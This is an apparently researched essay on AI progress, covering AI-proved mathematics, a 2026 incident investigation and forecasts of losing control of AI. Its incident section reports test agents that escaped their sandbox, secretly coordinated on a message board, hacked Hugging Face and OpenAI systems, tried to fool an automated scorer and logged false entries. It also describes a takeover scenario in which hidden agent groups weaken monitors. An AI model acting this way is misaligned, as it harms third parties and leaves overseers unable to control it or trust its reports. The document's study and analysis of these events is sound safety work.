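The first point needs human judgement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A reader could easily miss this. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 290 of them with Lean code, and Buzzard found that in around 38 of those the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but anyone who read only that a paper came "with Lean code" might have thought a computer had checked its main result.

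A valid proof may also give people little understanding of why a theorem is true. At Cohen's upper limit of 500 lines an hour, reading the 17 million lines would take 34,000 hours, or about 17 working years. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Reading it at the same speed would take about four weeks, and understanding it would take longer.

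*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that both versions passed Rubinstein's own checks. He is also writing a guide for human readers with help from three companies' AI systems. The 22 November draft ran to 265 pages but still relied on 13 statements it did not prove. So people knew the hypothesis was true before they could explain the proof to one another. They may well catch up, since mathematicians took about three years to work through Grigori Perelman's far shorter papers on the Poincaré conjecture.

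### Whether mathematics is for answers or understanding

Two months before the Riemann proof, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, himself included, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems but object to AI companies using such problems as benchmarks. Solving a famous problem used to be a sign of new ideas, which others would then discuss, simplify and teach. The medallists argue that problem-solving is only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding, which a flood of results could harm. By 16 September the declaration had more than 7,200 signatures.

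Another Fields medallist, Timothy Gowers, agreed with much of this but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that mathematicians want different things. Some solve problems to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding mainly to solve problems. Mathematicians of the second kind lose more if machines solve the problems first. Gowers's research group had been trying to build theorem-proving programs by studying how people find proofs. AI has now succeeded without those insights, which has removed one of the group's main reasons for the work.

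Other mathematicians welcome the change. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof that classifies all finite simple groups, for example, took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen works for a company that builds such systems, but he isn't alone. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász, who admits he fears for his job, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should preserve their ability to understand mathematics, not a stock of unsolved problems. Buzzard, who had spent years on his own Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, says in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he congratulated Anthropic when it finished first.

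The other respondent in *Two responses*, Levent Doğan, agrees that understanding is the goal but also blames mathematicians' own institutions. Universities have long hired people by counting their papers, so it would be strange, he writes, to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing them. As a remedy, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose in *Mathematics of the Future* that universities judge people more by talks, discussion, oral exams and mentoring, which show whether someone understands a subject.

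### Who gets the credit

If universities keep hiring based on published results, it matters who counts as the author. In November, Quanta Magazine described three practices in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves authorship for people. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes crediting a person only for what standard AI tools could not reproduce, such as choosing the problem or inventing a concept. Under that rule, a person's credit for the same work would shrink as AI tools improved.

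Some disputes are about how the AI got its ideas. In September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, summarises a statement by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. Buckmaster wrote that an OpenAI researcher had suggested he publish the result as sole author and leave out Alpöge, because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. He also raised the question of whether private sessions with OpenAI's programming tool had influenced the company's proof. This is one side's account. The mathematician Olga Holtz pointed out at the time that a Lean check can't settle such a question, because it only shows that a proof is correct.

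### Young mathematicians who expect to leave

In October, MIT graduate students Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff published a survey of 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. According to DeepTech, more than three quarters said the speed of AI's progress was reducing their motivation. More than half of those who used AI for research disliked using it, yet over 60% paid for subscriptions themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on one. They mostly feared falling behind colleagues who used it.

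The survey began as a questionnaire within one department and then spread, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also measured what people expected, not how many left. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and all of them before the Riemann proof, so respondents may since have become more pessimistic. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, takes the results to show that the field is dying. This evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, but if too few people enter the field, nobody will be left who can read the next proof or judge whether it proves the right statement.

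### The three fields compared

| | Chess and Go | Trading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people check the outputs? | They can see who wins, but often not why a move is good | They see profits and losses quickly, but still argue about what caused a crash | They can check that a proof is valid, but not by machine whether it is interesting |
| Who sets the goals? | Players and federations | Each firm, within regulators' limits | Mathematicians and, increasingly, AI companies |
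| Can people stop the process? | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, because an exchange can halt everyone at once | One company can stop, but its rivals may continue |
| What happens to skill? | Top players have improved | Work has moved from trading to programming | Unclear, but many young people expect to leave |

Chess is the only one of the three activities that people have kept for themselves, because a human game is worth watching even if a machine would play it better. Investors care about returns, so trading firms replaced staff with machines. Goldman Sachs had 600 people trading shares at its New York headquarters in 2000 and two in 2017. When the New York Stock Exchange closed its floor in March 2020 because of Covid-19, trading continued electronically. It could not now continue without the machines, because there are too few human traders to handle the orders.

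Mathematics could follow the path of chess or that of trading. If universities and the public value people who understand mathematics, they can keep paying mathematicians, as chess audiences keep paying players. If they pay only for new theorems, machines will be cheaper. Moving too fast could also limit the choice. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to translate mathematics into Lean but fear that doing it badly would cause lasting damage.

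### Why politics and war are different

Some mathematicians see their own experience as a warning to everyone else. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about AI's possible threat to humanity. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explains that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing, without relying on AI companies' claims. Their experience is good evidence of that speed, but much weaker evidence that people could supervise AI as well in other fields as they can in mathematics.

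Games and proofs are poor guides to politics or war, because a government can't practice a war the way a program practices chess, and its ministers may not agree on what counts as success. The enemy can also do things that no rule covers. Even in Go, researchers found the flaw in KataGo only because they could play against it as often as they liked.

Trading is the closest of the three to politics and war, because its machines act on the real world and respond to one another. But trading halts work because an exchange can stop every participant at the same time and cancel trades afterwards. No authority can do that to two armies, and a country that paused only its own weapons might lose. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what would trigger a halt, and each would have to trust that the other's machines would stop too.

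## Incidents in which AI agents acted without their developers' knowledge

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until a week after it ended.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, described what METR and Redwood Research found when OpenAI let them examine the records.

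### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without its usual safeguards against hacking. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

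The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up on these and instead looked for ways around the restrictions. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

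### Ten weeks from the first message to disclosure

During training, the agents had begun leaving each other messages through an internal service that supplied them with software. People at OpenAI saw parts of this several times before the attack.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI reports no sign that anyone noticed |
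| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the message board, and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Some gained administrator rights over the internal service | An alert led staff to the test and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Their heavy use crashed the service | Staff found the break-in, rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests |
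| 8 July | They set up a new message board | No alert |
| 11–13 July | About 700 attacked Hugging Face | No alert |
| 16–17 July | Some were still working inside OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | They gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network | An alert started an investigation, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
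| 20–21 July | They lost their message board, which staff shut down | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were already on the message board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined it. The agents divided up the work, and one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

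### What the agents were trying to do

Within hours of setting up the new message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. Most of them were therefore trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than looking for the answers.

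The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, and that this was the main motive for about 60. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents anticipated. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

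Wanting a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email a researcher to ask for access to data because it considered the plan manipulative, although the email would have been sent through a system that agents had already broken into. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did so.

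### Failures to trace and failures to understand

OpenAI failed to keep track of its agents in July. It had software that read models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not run it on these tests. The agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network triggered the alert on 19 July. If they had left that network alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover what they had done to Hugging Face.

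In late June, staff had traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and knew about the message board, but they did not see how serious it was. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that agents were coordinating with each other. They fixed the fault they had found and let the tests resume.

Little of this was due to opacity in the strict sense. The agents wrote down what they were doing, often in words anyone could follow, such as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", but nobody was reading what they wrote at the time.

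It is harder to explain why the models behaved this way. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe forbidden systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised messaging had become more common. OpenAI's explanation is that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour because it led to a correct result. This is plausible, but the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

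### Six days to read the records

OpenAI first invited the three investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts. It later invited them back twice and shared more data, bringing the totals to six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged 5 million tokens, one person would need about 160 working years to read them all.

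The investigators therefore relied on AI agents for most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. They made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which could make those agents look less deceptive than they were.

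Wijk and colleagues checked what they could, but had to take much of the analysis on trust. They found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed. They also say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

In about 7% of the transcripts, at least one entry misrepresented what the agent had done. All the false entries the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the automatic scorer, and there was only weak evidence that they were trying to deceive people. But people were reading the same records, and the investigators could not rule out having missed better forgeries.

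OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published findings. Wijk and colleagues state that they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their wording and redactions.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, shut down the research model and the models derived from it, and paused part of the training of its newest models while it improved security. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. The company has also begun training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

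In June, OpenAI staff let a test continue even though they knew something was wrong. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its detection methods with hindsight, and the next incident may look different. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting misbehaviour in one transcript is much easier than raising useful alarms across millions. People must also act on the alarms, which they did not always do in June and July.

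OpenAI wants severe problems to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents.

### Whether this was a step towards takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the July incident personally felt to her more than halfway to a full takeover. She was comparing it with a typical publicly known case of cheating from six months earlier, in which one agent altered a test so that it would pass.

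Cotra fears that after another jump of this size, agents might try to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company, and she expects them to be capable of it within about six months. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed over more and more of its work. She concedes that the agents in July were not trying very hard to hide from people.

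Others see the incident as agents gaming a test with weakened safeguards. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI", referring to the agent actions recovered from the attack. He separates what the models did from what the system around them allowed.

OpenAI describes an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent agents, and messages that led other agents astray. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. Even so, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

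A hundredfold reduction would help a great deal but would not rule out a repeat. As a crude estimate, it would cut the 700 attackers to seven, and in July a single agent found the passwords that gave the others their first access to Hugging Face accounts.

The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what such agents would do in other conditions. Researchers could test several of the disputed predictions.

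| Question | Result that would support Cotra's reading | Result that would support the narrower reading |
|---|---|---|
| What do agents do when every task is solvable? | They still break into other systems | They do the task |
| What do they do once they know they have passed? | They keep gathering access for the group | They stop |
| Whom do they try to deceive? | The people who supervise them | Only the automatic scorer |
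| What happens with normal safeguards in place? | Large groups still form | The behaviour almost disappears |
| What do later models do, after training against this behaviour? | They do it in ways that monitors miss | They rarely do it |

The agents' interest in the scorer fits the narrower reading, but their willingness to sacrifice their own results for the group fits it less well. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model regained administrator access to the internal service using material that earlier agents had left behind. This resembles the part of Cotra's scenario in which newer models continue what older ones began, but it doesn't show that the earlier and later agents shared a plan.

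METR's investigation could not settle the matter. It covered events only up to 13 July, so it left out the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's network, which may be the most relevant evidence for Cotra's fear. METR also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

Two similar cases became public within about two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic said on 30 July that Claude models had accessed three companies' systems during tests, and on 5 August news came out that a Meta model had hacked another company, also during testing. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) cites all three cases as evidence that AI is improving faster than people's ability to check it.

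In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, the researcher Thorsten Holz credits the companies for reporting these incidents but points out that people outside the companies had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. Hugging Face is a partial exception. It discovered the break-in itself, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have traced the attack. It still could not have learned what the agents were trying to do.

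### Who could investigate

On 24 July, while AI executives were demanding more details, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later published the report, but it alone decided what to include and when to release it. Küsters argues that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The exemption therefore covers tests in which developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

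METR had already proposed a set of questions for independent investigations of such incidents. Its agreement with OpenAI included versions of six of them, plus a question OpenAI added about whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. The agreement left out three of METR's questions, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Investigators who depend on a company's permission can't insist on an answer, whereas air accident investigators often can because the law gives them access to the wreckage and the flight recorders.

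Taylor, who runs an AI company and previously worked in the US government, proposes public, standardised testing tools for use during AI development. The newsletter Platformer reports that METR's findings also prompted debate about whether lawmakers should do more to control the pace of AI development.

Investigators with legal access to the records would still need a way to read them. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Investigators could have another company's model read the transcripts, which would reduce the risk of a model covering up for copies of itself. But the developer would have to give a competitor's system access to its secrets, and the investigators would still be trusting an AI system.

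### Why the reported incidents do not give a rate

Nobody can calculate how often such incidents happen from the disclosures that three companies made in about two weeks, though these may suggest that incidents are common. An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, recognises what it is and decides to report it. If companies noticed half of all incidents and published half of those, four published incidents would mean there were 16 in total. If they noticed a tenth and published a fifth of those, the total would be 200.

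Reports of incidents can also increase without any change in how agents behave. OpenAI's disclosure may have led other companies to search their old records, or made it easier for them to admit what they found.

The total number of tests is also unknown. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests but withheld more exact figures, and outsiders don't know how many agents AI companies run internally.

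Even a complete count of agents could give a misleading rate, such as 2% if 700 out of 35,000 joined an attack, because the agents did not decide independently. Hundreds joined only after one agent had found a way into Hugging Face's servers and another had shared it. If the first agent had failed, there might have been no attack, so repeating the same test could produce hundreds of attackers or none.

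## Surveys and forecasts of loss of control

Estimates of how likely people are to lose control of AI depend largely on judgement, because the reported incidents don't give a rate. Researchers have collected these judgements through surveys, forecasting panels and written scenarios.

### Asking AI researchers about disempowerment

In October 2023 AI Impacts emailed about 18,500 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. It received answers from 2,778 of them (15%) and published the results in 2024. Later surveys have mostly asked other questions, so in late 2026 researchers were still comparing new findings with the 2023 survey.

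In response to one question, 1,321 people estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large figures. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

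We can learn little from this question about whether respondents expected humans to become spectators, because it covers only disempowerment as severe as extinction. Someone who expected people to live comfortably without influencing anything could reasonably have answered 0%.

The low response rate is another problem. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but it couldn't know the views of the 85% who didn't respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* worry instead that asking about extinction encourages people to see AI as an existential threat.

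### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when every occupation would become fully automatable, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. Machines that could do every task could do every occupation, so the two 50% dates should be about the same, but they are 69 years apart.

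AI Impacts asked one group how likely AI was to cause human disempowerment, and a separate group how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI. The second group's median answer was higher, at 10%. Yet loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The second group may have given higher estimates because a specific story is easier to imagine.

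The answers also change quickly. The 2047 date had been 2060 in a survey just over a year earlier.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the answers that most are not especially concerned about that threat. This is compatible with a median of 5%, since a person can take a small chance of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about a harm they see every week.

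Researchers who worry about other things may still think AI is advancing too fast. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

Survey results can depend even more on who answers than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a slightly altered version of the disempowerment question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event on AI risk probably worry about it more than most.

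### When AI might outperform professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports forecasts from a panel that includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. Panel members estimated when a commercial AI system could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

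Those dates assume that it happens before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s. The institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that such AI existed, which might be some time after it arrived.

Anthropic's staff seem to expect much faster progress than the American public does. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), the company reported that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve.

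| Who answered | What AI would have to do | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Every occupation, fully | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost | 2050, if it happens this century |
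| Anthropic staff, 2026 | Make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |

Anthropic's staff and the institute's experts could both be right, because AI could make a great discovery in one science long before it could do the work of every lawyer, accountant and manager.

None of these milestones measures control. People could still make the important decisions after all of them are reached, or could lose control much earlier by delegating to weaker systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer by asking about governments. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Panellists with higher forecasts argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

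### Forecasts that events have already tested

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have often been too low. In April 2026 the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The institute's experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and its superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the progress the panel expected in eight months had arrived within three weeks.

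Mathematics also moved faster than many experts expected. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI no more than a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it at least 81%. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026.

Superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median specialist put it at 3%.

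The risk of extinction depends not only on AI capability but also on whether developers can align their systems and how governments respond. A forecaster who underestimated AI progress in mathematics might still be right about those, so the errors on mathematics don't establish that both groups underestimated extinction as well. Nobody has a record of predicting human disempowerment, because it has never happened. Showing that a forecaster's 5% estimates are accurate takes dozens of cases, and disempowerment would provide only one.

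### What AI 2027 got right and wrong

A scenario is one story told in detail. The details make it easier to check, but they make the whole story less likely to come true. If it has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

The best-known loss-of-control scenario is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the story, a leading American company builds coding agents and uses them to speed up its own research. During 2027, AI takes over nearly all of that research. It also starts to reason in activations instead of words, so the staff can no longer follow its reasoning. They find evidence that their best system is misaligned, but a Chinese rival is only months behind.

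The story has two endings. In one, the company carries on, people hand over more and more decisions, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company goes back to a model whose reasoning people can read, and a small committee ends up with enormous power.

Several of the early steps were due by the end of 2026.

| Step | Date in the scenario | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
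| Agents can use a computer and write code, but are unreliable | Mid-2025 | Correct, though scores on a test of computer use rose more slowly than predicted |
| AI makes the leading company's methods improve 50% faster | Early 2026 | Close. In the spring, Todd estimated a gain of about 20% in overall progress, which also depends on chips |
| China merges its main AI efforts into one state-led project | Mid-2026 | No sign of this. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu are still separate companies |
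| AI disrupts the job market for junior programmers | Late 2026 | Hard to score. AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, but hiring depends on much else |
| AI doubles the speed at which methods improve | By the end of 2026 | Probably correct. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled in speed |

In February 2026 the *AI 2027* team scored its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, though most of its other predictions were on track. At that pace, events that the scenario places in September 2027 would happen around the end of 2028. The team had moved its expected dates later during 2025 but moved them earlier again in 2026 as progress sped up.

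FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks how the dates predicted by 15 forecasters, including three of the scenario's authors, changed between 2023 and April 2026. FutureSearch contributed to the original forecast, so it isn't a fully independent judge. The record is still useful because a forecaster who keeps moving a date in the same direction was probably too slow to respond to the evidence.

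The scenario's forecast of the speed of research has held up well, but many people who doubt that AI will take over could have made the same forecast. The scenario's most distinctive claim is that a misaligned system will deceive its developers and that competition will stop them from shutting it down. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are only a partial parallel, since most of them were trying to get a good score on a test and OpenAI did shut them down.

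Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't treat their story as inevitable. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 they proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies, and spreading power among more companies and countries.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about automated AI research. They warned that AI's abilities might grow faster than people could understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

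Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had talked to wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to check that everyone did. They didn't want a pause now.

The letter's signatories include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. The list had 1,134 names on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz quotes a rough first-day count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Staff who had not signed may have disagreed, hesitated or not yet seen the letter.

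The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports the main objections to the request. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote that the companies "could just stop". Others suspected them of wanting rules that would keep out new competitors.

Sinofsky's objection is partly valid for chief executives, who can slow their own companies but face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Catalini's objection is harder to answer, which is why the signatories asked for an international effort. Even national security professionals have doubts about racing whatever the risk. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, IST's survey of these professionals in the United States, 61% thought the chance of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would accept to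 keep America's lead.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft. He wanted it to mention an option to stop, and objected that security measures would be useless against AI that was rapidly improving itself. Some signatories had the opposite concern. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

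### What company staff and the public expect

Some insiders give much more alarming estimates than the letter. Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists other insiders' estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these figures would make no sense because each describes a different event.

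In 2019, Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Staff at AI companies have seen unreleased models and internal results, so their views deserve attention. But many own shares whose value depends on people believing that AI will be very powerful. People who expect little from AI also seldom join these companies, so even honest staff would not be a fair sample of informed opinion.

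Ordinary Americans are also worried. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% of the 1,770 adults in an October 2025 YouGov poll thought AI was likely to advance beyond human control. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, 56% named dependence on AI for thinking as a fear, and only job losses were named more often. These polls are weak evidence of what AI will do, but they suggest that people may keep delegating to AI despite their worries.

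### AI systems as forecasters

People may soon delegate forecasting too. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* separately compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points a year earlier.

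A tie doesn't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that trained people would keep up with AI at forecasting, but the gap closed quickly. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that combining superforecasters with AI works best. That may be true while the two are about equal, but in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI alone outperformed people alone.

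When asked the AI Impacts disempowerment question, 241 AI models gave an average answer of 10.2%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied far less than the human researchers' had. But the models learned from much of the same text, so 241 similar answers may provide little more evidence than one.

Even an AI model that had won every forecasting contest would have no track record of predicting human disempowerment. It might also be one of the systems that could cause the outcome it is forecasting.
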